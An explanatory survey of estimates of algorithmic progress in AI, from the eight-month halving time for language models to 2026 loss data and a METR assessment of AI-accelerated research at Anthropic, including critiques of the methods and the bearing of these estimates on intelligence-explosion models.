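# Measured rates of algorithmic progress in AI and their use in models of an intelligence explosion

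## How is algorithmic progress measured, and where does the eight-month figure come from?

Algorithmic progress in AI is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a system to a fixed level of performance. It comes from better network designs and training procedures, but also from better training data, so some writers prefer the term "software progress". The best-known estimate, from 2024, is that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months.

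The rate of algorithmic progress matters because it affects what could happen if AI systems take over AI research. Better software makes AI systems more capable, or lets developers run more of them on the same chips. Systems that do the research could then improve the software again, perhaps faster than before. In a newsletter essay for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, Anson Ho treats the speed of software progress as central to whether such a loop would take off. The outcome depends on how much a given amount of research effort improves efficiency, and nobody can estimate that without knowing how fast efficiency has risen.

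### Units

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) times the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text. The model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pre-training. Later stages that shape its abilities, such as reinforcement learning, are called post-training. The eight-month figure applies only to pre-training.

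Researchers usually judge pre-training by the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text held out from its training. Many papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

If a new method reaches the same loss as an old one with half the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 2, because the old method would need twice as much compute to match it. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the total efficiency gain since a reference date. A training run of $10^{24}$ FLOP that uses methods four times as efficient as those of the reference date has an effective compute of $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP.

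The halving time is the time it takes for the compute needed for fixed performance to fall by half. Papers often give the same number as the doubling time of effective compute. A halving time of $T$ months means an annual gain of $2^{12/T}$, so 16 months corresponds to 1.7x a year, 9 months to 2.5x and 8 months to 2.8x. The annual gain rises steeply as the halving time gets shorter, reaching 8x at 4 months and 64x at 2 months.

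### Earlier estimates from image recognition

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used the most direct method, which is to fix a level of performance and measure how much training compute later designs need to reach it. They chose the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 network that prompted widespread interest in neural networks. Their copy of AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They trained later networks from open-source code and measured the compute each one needed to match AlexNet.

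The count is the number of operations per image, times the number of images, times the number of passes through the dataset. AlexNet took 90 passes at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took 4 passes at 0.39 billion. Since the images are the same, the reduction is $(90 \times 0.77)/(4 \times 0.39)$, or about 44x. That is $2^{5.46}$, so the compute required halved about five and a half times in 84 months, or once every 15.4 months. Hernandez and Brown give the halving time as 16 months. They estimate that Moore's law, the historical trend in hardware, would have given an 11x improvement over the same period.

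Fairly small choices change this number. If AlexNet had been trained for only 62 passes, enough to reach 99.6% of its final accuracy, the gain would have been 30x. Lowering the newer networks' learning rate more smoothly during training often raised their measured efficiency by 2x to 4x without meaningfully affecting final accuracy.

The method is also biased because it only counts progress made after somebody has reached the chosen level of performance. It leaves out whatever compute AlexNet itself saved compared with scaling up earlier systems, so Hernandez and Brown think 44x is probably too low as a measure of overall algorithmic progress. They found a much faster rate in machine translation, where a 2017 system matched one from three years earlier with 61x less compute (a halving time of about six months). They also made an early estimate of the growth in effective compute, multiplying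 a 25x efficiency gain up to 2018 by a 300,000x increase in the compute used for the largest training runs. They describe the result, 7.5 million x, as more speculative than their other figures.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, objected to measuring progress against a fixed accuracy threshold. An early network might need an arbitrarily large amount of compute to reach today's accuracy, so progress looks faster when the target is harder. To illustrate this, they estimated that the compute needed halves every 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy (counting only the first guess) and every 0.67 months for a target of 88%.

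Erdil and Besiroglu therefore dropped the threshold and fitted an equation to the published results of many ImageNet models. In the equation, accuracy depends on an effective compute budget and an effective data budget, which grow with the actual amount of compute or data and with the calendar year. The rate of progress is the amount of extra compute that would have improved accuracy as much as one more year did. The fitted coefficients are 0.159 per year and 0.154 per unit of log compute, so the compute needed for a given accuracy halves every $\ln 2 \times 0.154/0.159$ years, or about 8 months. After refitting the equation to random resamples of the data (bootstrapping), they report a mean halving time of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months.

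That interval contains the earlier figure of 16 months, so the two results are consistent. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the gap partly to AlexNet's low accuracy, which is easy to match, and partly to faster software libraries, whose effect their method captures. The second reason seems weaker, because a faster library mostly does the same operations in less time. It would affect the result only where they had to infer a model's compute from its training time.

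### The estimate for language models

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to text. They gathered more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, mostly from about 200 papers, and ran 25 of the evaluations themselves. They could use about 231 of the models, those with a known publication date, parameter count, training dataset size and perplexity on one of three standard test texts: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank, an older corpus. For the main fit they kept at most three models per paper, which removed about 50 of them.

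Their starting point is a scaling law, an equation that predicts loss from the size of the model and its dataset. This one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 along with a model named Chinchilla:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and dataset, because text is not perfectly predictable. The second term is the extra loss from using a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from using finite data.

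Nothing in this law depends on the date. Ho and colleagues bring in the date by assuming that better methods act as if the model and the dataset were larger than they are, by a factor that grows exponentially with time:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

where $Y$ is the publication date and $Y_0$ a reference year. The equation that they fit is the scaling law with these two quantities in place of $N$ and $D$. Even if the model and the dataset stay the same size, both penalties then shrink exponentially as the years pass, the first at the rate $\alpha_{\text{year}} = \alpha\alpha'$ and the second at the rate $\beta_{\text{year}} = \beta\beta'$. This is a strong assumption. Efficiency grows at one constant rate for the whole period and depends on nothing except the date. Taken literally, as Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in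 Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out, it rules out one lab having better algorithms than another in the same year, and the resulting selection bias could push the estimate in either direction.

The halving time follows in two steps. Effective data doubles when $e^{\beta' T} = 2$, so its doubling time is $T_D = (\beta/\beta_{\text{year}})\ln 2$, and likewise $T_N = (\alpha/\alpha_{\text{year}})\ln 2$ for effective parameters. Compute is proportional to $N$ times $D$, so the two growth rates add, and the doubling times combine as

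$$T_C = \left(\frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}\right)^{-1}$$

With the best-fit values $\beta = 0.040$ and $\beta_{\text{year}} = 0.036$, effective data doubles in a little over 9 months. Effective parameters take almost 12 years to double, with $\alpha = 0.068$ and $\alpha_{\text{year}} = 0.004$. Together these give a doubling time of 8.7 months for effective compute. Ho and colleagues also refit the model on 100 resamples of the data and get a median doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to growth of 2.7x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 6.3x.

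Neither yearly rate differs significantly from zero on its own. Across the resamples, one tends to go up when the other goes down, and only the combined rate is reasonably stable. The fit therefore doesn't support the conclusion that almost all the progress came from using data better. The equation also can't separate the effect of cleaner training text from that of algorithms that learn more from the same text.

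The equation above is one of about 90 versions that Ho and colleagues tried. Some versions had a separate rate of progress for each benchmark, some allowed progress only in data or only in parameters, and a few let the exponents change over time. To compare them, they fitted each version to all the models except one, predicted the result for the one left out, and repeated this for every model. Their preferred version lets $A$ and $B$ differ between benchmarks, shares everything else, and sets $E$ to zero because it is hard to estimate from the data. It accounts for about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Another version scored very slightly better but had two more parameters, so they chose the simpler one.

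The central estimate holds up fairly well under these changes. Pooling the ten best versions gives 7.8 months, though with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6, and putting $E$ back in gives 8.8. A cruder check is to track how much compute later models needed to match Megatron-LM, GPT-2 and Gopher, which gives 14.9, 5.9 and 6.9 months respectively. But versions with changing exponents, in which the size of an efficiency gain depends on the scale of training, predicted the held-out models almost as well as the preferred version. It's therefore unclear from the data whether a single halving time is the right description.

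### Transformers, scale and the 22,000x total

Ho and colleagues also estimated the contribution of the transformer, the network design introduced in 2017 that most large language models use. They added a term that lets transformers have a proportionally lower loss than other designs of the same size, date and training data, and fitted it to 103 transformers and 127 other models. The estimated reduction in loss is only 4.6%, but loss falls so slowly with compute that achieving the same reduction by scale alone would take 7.2x more compute (95% interval 3.3x to 45.7x). If the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, that is about two years of progress.

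The improvement in language models can't be divided between algorithms and scale by simple subtraction, because the factors interact. The benefit of more data, for example, depends on whether the model has already grown, and vice versa. Ho and colleagues followed Erdil and Besiroglu in handling this problem with Shapley values, a tool from game theory. The procedure goes from the old model to the new one by changing one factor at a time, records how much each change improves the predicted performance, and averages over every possible order of changes.

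This analysis attributes 81% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3 to more parameters and data, and 19% to better efficiency. Between an early 2018 transformer and GPT-2 a year later, the split is 95% to 5%. Across the pairs of models examined, scaling accounts for roughly 60-95% of the gains and algorithms for 5-40%. The algorithmic share was larger in image recognition, where Erdil and Besiroglu put it at 25-70%.

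Algorithms can account for a small share of the gains even when the halving time is short. Physical training compute was doubling about every six months over this period, faster than efficiency was improving.

Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. They got this figure by compounding their estimated rate of progress over nine years, an extrapolation they call naive. No pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000x, partly because hardly anyone in 2014 trained a language model on enough compute for such a comparison. They also warn that some innovations may do little or nothing at small scale, so the figure is not evidence that a tiny model with every modern technique could match a model thousands of times its size.

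The total is also very sensitive to the halving time. Over nine years, halving every 8.4 months compounds to about 7,400x, while halving every 7.5 months compounds to about 22,000x, three times as much.

### Later revisions

The numbers above come from the March 2024 preprint, and Ho and colleagues report different ones in the version published at the NeurIPS conference later that year. The preferred equation now gives a halving time of 6.1 months, and pooling across versions of the equation gives 7.5. The transformer's gain rises to 9.6x. The abstract still gives a halving time of approximately eight months, but now with a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months. The eight-month figure is therefore close to the preferred equation's result in the preprint and to the pooled result in the published paper.

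| Version of the estimate | Halving time (months) | Interval (months) | Central annual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred equation | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 (95%) | 2.7x |
| Preprint, ten best equations pooled | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 (95%) | 2.9x |
| Preprint, preferred equation with $E$ included | 8.8 | 4.2 to 18.7 (95%) | 2.6x |
| Published paper, preferred equation | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) | 3.9x |
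| Published paper, equations pooled | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 (90%) | 3.0x |

Whitfill later found an error in the study's code. Anson Ho, a joint first author of the paper, says in the newsletter essay for Epoch AI that the error didn't change the numbers very much. The essay lists the study's result as 3x a year, with an interval from 1.5x to 64x that reflects updated data. Those limits correspond to halving times of about 20 and 2 months, so this is essentially the wide interval in the published abstract, though the essay labels it 95% and the abstract 90%.

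The interval is wide enough to allow very different histories. Over nine years, 1.5x a year comes to about 38x in total, while 64x a year comes to more than $10^{16}$. The larger total is hard to believe, and Ho and colleagues say in a footnote that they have reason to be sceptical of the fast end, but the slow end is harder to dismiss.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the benchmarks. By the preprint's estimate, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%. Switching one older network from whole words to word fragments lowered it by about 30%, and adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size cut perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. Each change lowered perplexity more than three years of measured progress would. Ho and colleagues expect such effects to show up mostly as noise or as a one-time shift, and they doubt that changes in evaluation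 could account for the whole trend. They also concede that better algorithms and larger training runs tended to arrive together, which makes it hard to separate their effects with any statistical fit.

The method also cannot reliably show how the rate of progress changed from year to year. Ho and colleagues allowed the rate to change once, at a date they chose. When that date was the start of 2017, progress looked much faster afterward than before, but for other cutoff years between 2016 and 2020 the difference was usually marginal. The eight-month figure is an average over 2012 to 2023, and most of the models used to estimate it are far smaller than those developers train today.

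## How fast is progress on more recent evidence?

Researchers who study models released since 2023 mostly find progress faster than 2.8x a year, the rate implied by the eight-month halving time. Their central estimates range from about 3x to 60x a year, and much of that spread comes from differences in method.

### Two ways to draw the trend

All of these estimates are observational. Researchers collect data on the training compute, release date and capability of existing models, and infer a rate of progress from them. They often have to guess the compute because many developers don't publish it. Capability is hard to track over several years because models soon reach the top score on any one benchmark.

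The simpler method, which Anson Ho calls "lines on a graph" in the essay for Epoch AI, starts from a single capability level. The researcher finds the first model to reach that level, then every later model that reached it with less training compute than any before, and draws a line through these models. The slope of the line gives the annual fall in the compute needed to reach that level.

Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied this method to models from 2023 to 2025. He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and fitted a separate line at every fifth point of the index. The median slope was 1.21 orders of magnitude a year, or 16x. The mean, weighted by Scher's own judgement, was 1.76 orders of magnitude, or nearly 60x. The corresponding halving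 times are about three and two months.

Each line is fitted to very few models. At an index score of 45, six models from a seven-month period give a slope of about 30,000x a year. At a score of 50, two models released five weeks apart give 2.1x a year. Scher gave the line at 50 no weight in the mean, but weighted the line at 45 as much as most of the others. Without this implausible line, the weighted mean would be 1.39 orders of magnitude a year, or 25x, instead of 60x. The median seems the better summary because it is much less sensitive to such outliers.

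One commenter objected that the result came mainly from two wasteful models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. If a developer makes up for poor algorithms with huge amounts of compute, the next model to match its performance will seem far more efficient, even if its methods are ordinary. Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted mean fell from 1.76 to 1.64 orders of magnitude a year (44x), and the median stayed at 16x. The commenter then withdrew the claim that the two models were the main cause, but said that the drop was large for removing only two data points and that Grok 3 alone had probably caused it.

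A related problem remains in the rerun because the dataset leaves out proprietary models with no good compute estimate. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and may well have used less compute. If so, the line for that level starts too high and is too steep.

The other method fits one equation to all the models at once, with capability depending on training compute and release date. Ho and colleagues did this in 2024, using perplexity as the measure of capability. Two or three models can't set the slope by themselves, but the estimate depends on the equation being right. Whitfill objects that the 2024 equation ignores differences between labs. Ho concedes that this is potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal", because progress could be as much as nine times slower than the paper estimated.

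A later paper by Ho and others, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), addresses the short life of benchmarks by putting models tested on different ones on a single capability scale. It estimates a gain of 6x a year, but its other methods give 10x and 20x. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate only 3x. In February 2026 Ho's own best guess, including post-training, was 10x, though he said it could easily change. Scher expected 20x for the year after his study, with an even wider interval.

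| Estimate | Central annual gain | Other results or range | Central halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3x | | 7.6 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6x | 10x and 20x by other methods | 4.6 |
| Ho's judgement, February 2026 | 10x | 2x to 50x (80%) | 3.6 |
| Scher, median of lines | 16x | 16x without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B | 3.0 |
| Scher, weighted mean of lines | 57x | 44x without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B | 2.1 |
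| Scher's expectation for the next year | 20x | 2x to 200x (80%) | 2.8 |

A comparison of individual models fits the lowest estimates in this table better than the highest. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Ho's essay uses other GPT models to estimate how much extra compute the same improvement would have required with the old methods, and the result is equivalent to algorithmic progress of 2x to 5x a year.

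Prices offer another check, although they reflect the cost of running models rather than training them. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) studied the cost of reaching a given benchmark score between April 2024 and November 2025, and found that overall progress was closer to 10x than 1,000x. They measured the cost of running the whole benchmark instead of the price per token, because reasoning models can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, they estimated that algorithmic efficiency improved about 3x a year after accounting for competition between sellers and cheaper hardware. The essay also quotes a 2025 guess of about 4x from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

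### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher measured how fast developers match a capability that someone else has already reached. A model of an intelligence explosion instead requires the rate at which better software would improve the most capable systems if compute stayed the same.

Catching up is easier in some ways than getting there first. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation) or use the large model to write training data. DistilBERT, an early example in Ho's essay, kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT with only about 3% of its training compute. That is a gain of more than 30x for anyone who already has BERT, but it would not have helped anyone create BERT. The first developer to reach a capability also shows others that it is possible, and sometimes reveals how to achieve it.

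The frontier rate isn't necessarily lower, though. If extra compute brings sharply diminishing returns for the best models, matching even a modest software improvement through scale alone would take an enormous amount of compute, so the compute-equivalent gain would be large. The frontier rate is also harder to measure, because it depends on how well the old methods would have worked at a scale where nobody tried them. Catch-up rates of 16x or 60x are therefore weak evidence about the frontier rate, which is the one that matters for an intelligence explosion.

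### Post-training

None of the estimates in Ho's survey fully captures improvements in post-training because, according to Ho, developers have published too little about their post-training compute for anyone to fit a reliable trend. This is a serious gap, since much of the recent progress came from reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. These models also use more compute for each answer, so training compute no longer accounts for all the compute needed to reach a given score. If the training compute needed for that score falls, part of the drop may reflect a shift of compute from training to use.

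Ho and Berg estimated that the training behind early reasoning models was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in compute. This is a one-time gain, not an annual rate. If it had arrived in a year when pre-training efficiency also rose by 3x, the combined gain that year would have been 30x, and the rate could then have fallen back to 3x.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) uses a different method to measure the contribution of everything outside pre-training. It fits an equation to the scores of 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. The equation uses only a model's release date and the loss of its base model (the model as it was after pre-training). At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%)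 of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models.

So about half of the pace would remain if the loss stopped improving, at least among these models. Methods that measure models by their loss, including the one behind the eight-month figure, miss that half. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

### Did the pace change in 2026?

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI released on 22 November 2026, gives the log-perplexity, or loss, of the company's base models. Leading developers had rarely shared this kind of data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and OpenAI has since reached a loss below 0.8.

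Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The series covers 13 models, which OpenAI tested on a fixed set of held-out data from its own codebase. In a fit with two straight segments, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about 4 to 10.

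This is not a sevenfold increase in the rate of algorithmic progress, because the loss depends on training compute as well as efficiency. Over a limited range, the relationship is roughly

$$\text{annual fall in loss} = k\,(g_C + g_A)$$

where $g_C$ is the annual growth in training compute and $g_A$ the annual growth in efficiency, both in orders of magnitude, and $k$ is the fall in loss from a tenfold increase in effective compute. The published curve gives only the left-hand side. Suppose, purely for illustration, that $k$ is 0.1. A fall of 0.156 a year would then mean that effective compute was growing by 1.56 orders of magnitude, or 36x, a year. If training compute grew 12x a year, efficiency grew 3x, which is no faster than before. If training compute stayed flat, efficiency grew 36x. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the data but wanted to see the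 same plot against training FLOP, which would help to separate these cases.

The flat stretch before 2026 is just as ambiguous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But the curve would also stay flat if a developer used efficiency gains to build smaller, cheaper models with the same loss.

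In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) gives a fairly ordinary explanation for the break, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years and then fixed the problem. The break coincides with a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI applied a backlog of ordinary human research and had plenty of unused room to scale, so several larger training runs could follow in quick succession. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat. That seems right, since it requires no change in the underlying rate of discovery.

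Some of the break could also come from how progress was measured. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected switch would hide some progress before 2026 and make the later fall look more abrupt. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes it is possible, partly because OpenAI admits it had little held-out data. Another criticism is that recent models train on more code, which would make them look better on a test made of code. Ivanov's results are some evidence against this, because the losses of open-weight models on code and on web text correlate strongly.

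Anthropic published a loss curve on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presents it as a response to Pachocki. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, according to METR's analysis as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels aren't directly comparable. The pattern fits gw's account, in which much of the sharp break reflects a delay at one company.

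Neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index starts rising faster when OpenAI's loss starts to fall quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses METR's index to track public models. In a 5 December note, which Techkoll describes, three METR researchers suggest why the indices and the loss might follow different patterns. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason through a problem. If OpenAI mainly improved prediction in some years and the use of output tokens in others, a capability index could rise steadily while the loss moved in steps. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and such notes get less review than its research reports.

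Earlier models fit the idea. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Kaplan likewise found that large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic greatly raised capability but hardly changed the loss. Halving times for fixed loss and for fixed capability can therefore diverge, and they probably have since reasoning models arrived.

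### Has AI already sped up progress at Anthropic?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that AI systems are speeding up their own development. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3x or 3x.

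The main quantitative support comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9x as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5x to 2.8x. Other reasonable analysis choices give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. With models from all developers included, the speed-up is only 1.4x. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

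METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. Readers can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR also says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

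The public data allow a different reading. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, nostalgebraist responded to the assessment by splitting the ECI trend by company. The industry's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, around when reasoning models arrived, but mainly because OpenAI sped up. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Nobody credits coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because they weren't good enough then. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't have the same cause as OpenAI's, with large-scale reinforcement learning arriving later.

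Independent evidence supports the first half of this argument. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from April 2026, found an acceleration on three of four capability measures, with reasoning models on a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. The exception was a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The argument is less secure for Anthropic, because it rests on inferring a cause from the timing and size of a change in sparse data, and METR saw internal evidence that outsiders haven't. But the late arrival of reinforcement learning would explain a doubling without any help from AI researchers, and METR allows for non-AI causes at the start.

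A third possibility is that a larger model caused part of the change. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the pseudonymous dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the points also fit a one-time jump with Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, followed by a slope 1.63x as steep as before. METR's assessment is evidence against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration is harder to exclude. Any part of the jump that came from a bigger training run should be attributed to scale, not software.

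Even a confirmed doubling in the rate of capability growth would not establish the rate of software progress. Suppose that index scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, and that effective compute had been growing 10x a year, with 4x from more training compute and 2.5x from better software. Scores would then rise twice as fast if effective compute grew 100x a year. If training compute still grew 4x, software would have to supply 25x, a halving time of 2.6 months. If training compute grew 40x, software would still supply only 2.5x.

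## How much of the measured gain comes from new algorithms rather than data and scale?

The estimates above count any improvement that growth in training compute doesn't explain as software progress. Some of that remainder may be statistical error, and much of the rest may come from better data or from running a few old inventions at larger scale, rather than from a steady stream of new algorithms.

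### Labs choose how much compute to use

The equation behind the eight-month figure ignores differences in efficiency between models from the same date. According to a commenter on Steve Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, with about a tenth of the compute. Gopher may have had better data, since its training set contained about twenty times as much text from books.

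Whitfill shows what such differences do to the estimate, using a simplified case in which only the amount of data limits performance. The logarithm of the loss is then

$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}(Y - Y_0) - \beta\epsilon$$

where $D$ is the number of training tokens, $Y$ is the date and $\epsilon$ is how far a lab's methods are ahead of or behind the trend. The rate of progress is $\beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$. Nobody can observe $\epsilon$, so the regression leaves it out. If labs with better methods also use more data, the regression gives data the credit for some of what the methods achieved. It then overestimates $\beta$ and underestimates progress. If labs with better methods use less data, it overestimates progress.

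Labs with better algorithms could plausibly use either more data or less. A lab with a large, well-run data operation probably has good algorithms too. But a lab whose algorithms are far ahead can release the best model without a huge dataset, and may see no reason to pay for one.

To see how large the error could be, Whitfill ran simulations using the real dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study and an assumed true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% a year when the correlation between data and quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These numbers depend heavily on how much the labs are assumed to differ, and Whitfill advises against taking them too seriously.

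Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the algorithm fixed can't suffer from this bias. They give a $\beta$ of about 0.37, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of about 0.04, which suggests that the bias makes algorithmic progress look faster than it is. Since $\beta$ is in the denominator, replacing 0.04 with 0.37 divides the logarithmic growth rate by about nine. Progress of 2.8x a year becomes $2.8^{1/9}$, or about 1.1x, and the halving time goes from eight months to six years.

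Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and says the two values of $\beta$ could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. Whitfill's formulas also suggest that selection can't explain the whole gap. A correlation strong enough to pull $\beta$ from 0.37 to 0.04 would also raise $\beta_{\text{year}}$ by about 0.33 times the yearly growth in $\ln D$. The fitted $\beta_{\text{year}}$ is only 0.036, so the true value would be negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year, and they grew much faster than that.

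Part of the gap probably comes from a difference in what the exponents measure. The preferred equation in the 2024 study sets the irreducible loss to zero, so its exponents describe the fall in the whole loss, while the experimental exponents describe only the fall in the part that training can remove. Setting the irreducible loss to zero shrinks both $\beta$ and $\beta_{\text{year}}$, so the effect largely cancels out of their ratio. Correcting $\beta$ alone would therefore exaggerate the error. The ninefold figure looks too pessimistic, although the bias is real and nobody knows its size.

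In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho still thinks, despite this criticism, that algorithmic progress is several-fold a year, partly because different methods agree on this. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Whitfill's point applies to almost any estimate from observational data. In the equation fitted in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, for example, a lower estimate of compute's contribution means a higher estimate of efficiency's. As one solution, Whitfill suggests experiments in which researchers randomly assign the compute or the algorithm.

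### Gains that grow with compute

In experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) took a transformer of 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components made little difference. A newer activation function gave a gain of 1.17x, and a newer way of encoding word positions gave 1.44x. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed efficiency by less than 5%.

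Gundlach and colleagues also compared the full modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the type of recurrent network that was standard in language modelling before the transformer. The gains from separate components multiply to 21.7x, but the full transformer was only 7.9x as efficient as the LSTM. Testing components one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed. The researchers compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than it did in the Model T.

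Adding rough estimates from other papers for mixture-of-experts designs (2x), better datasets (3x) and better tokenizers (1.6x) brings the total to about 76x. That is about 1/290 of the 22,000x that Ho and colleagues extrapolated.

Most of the missing gain could come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained modern transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes and found that the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.093 for the transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. The transformer's advantage therefore grows as compute to the power $0.093/0.067 - 1 \approx 0.39$. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4, so it grows roughly 500-fold between $10^{15}$ FLOP, where they measured the 7.9x gain, and $10^{22}$ FLOP, the compute of a large training run in their 2023 data.

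The other scale-dependent change is a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. A 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on bigger models. The Chinchilla paper showed in 2022 that data should grow about as fast as the model. The mistake wasted little compute in small training runs but more and more in larger ones.

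| Change | Extrapolated gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total in log terms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352x | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7x | 16% |
| Changes with the same benefit at every scale | 2.6x | 12% |
| Total | 3,360x | 100% |

Two inventions account for 88% of the gain, and most of their value appeared only as developers trained larger models. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, total progress over the period may have been only about 20x, less than the 32x that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to a decade of Moore's law. These figures are from the November 2026 revision.

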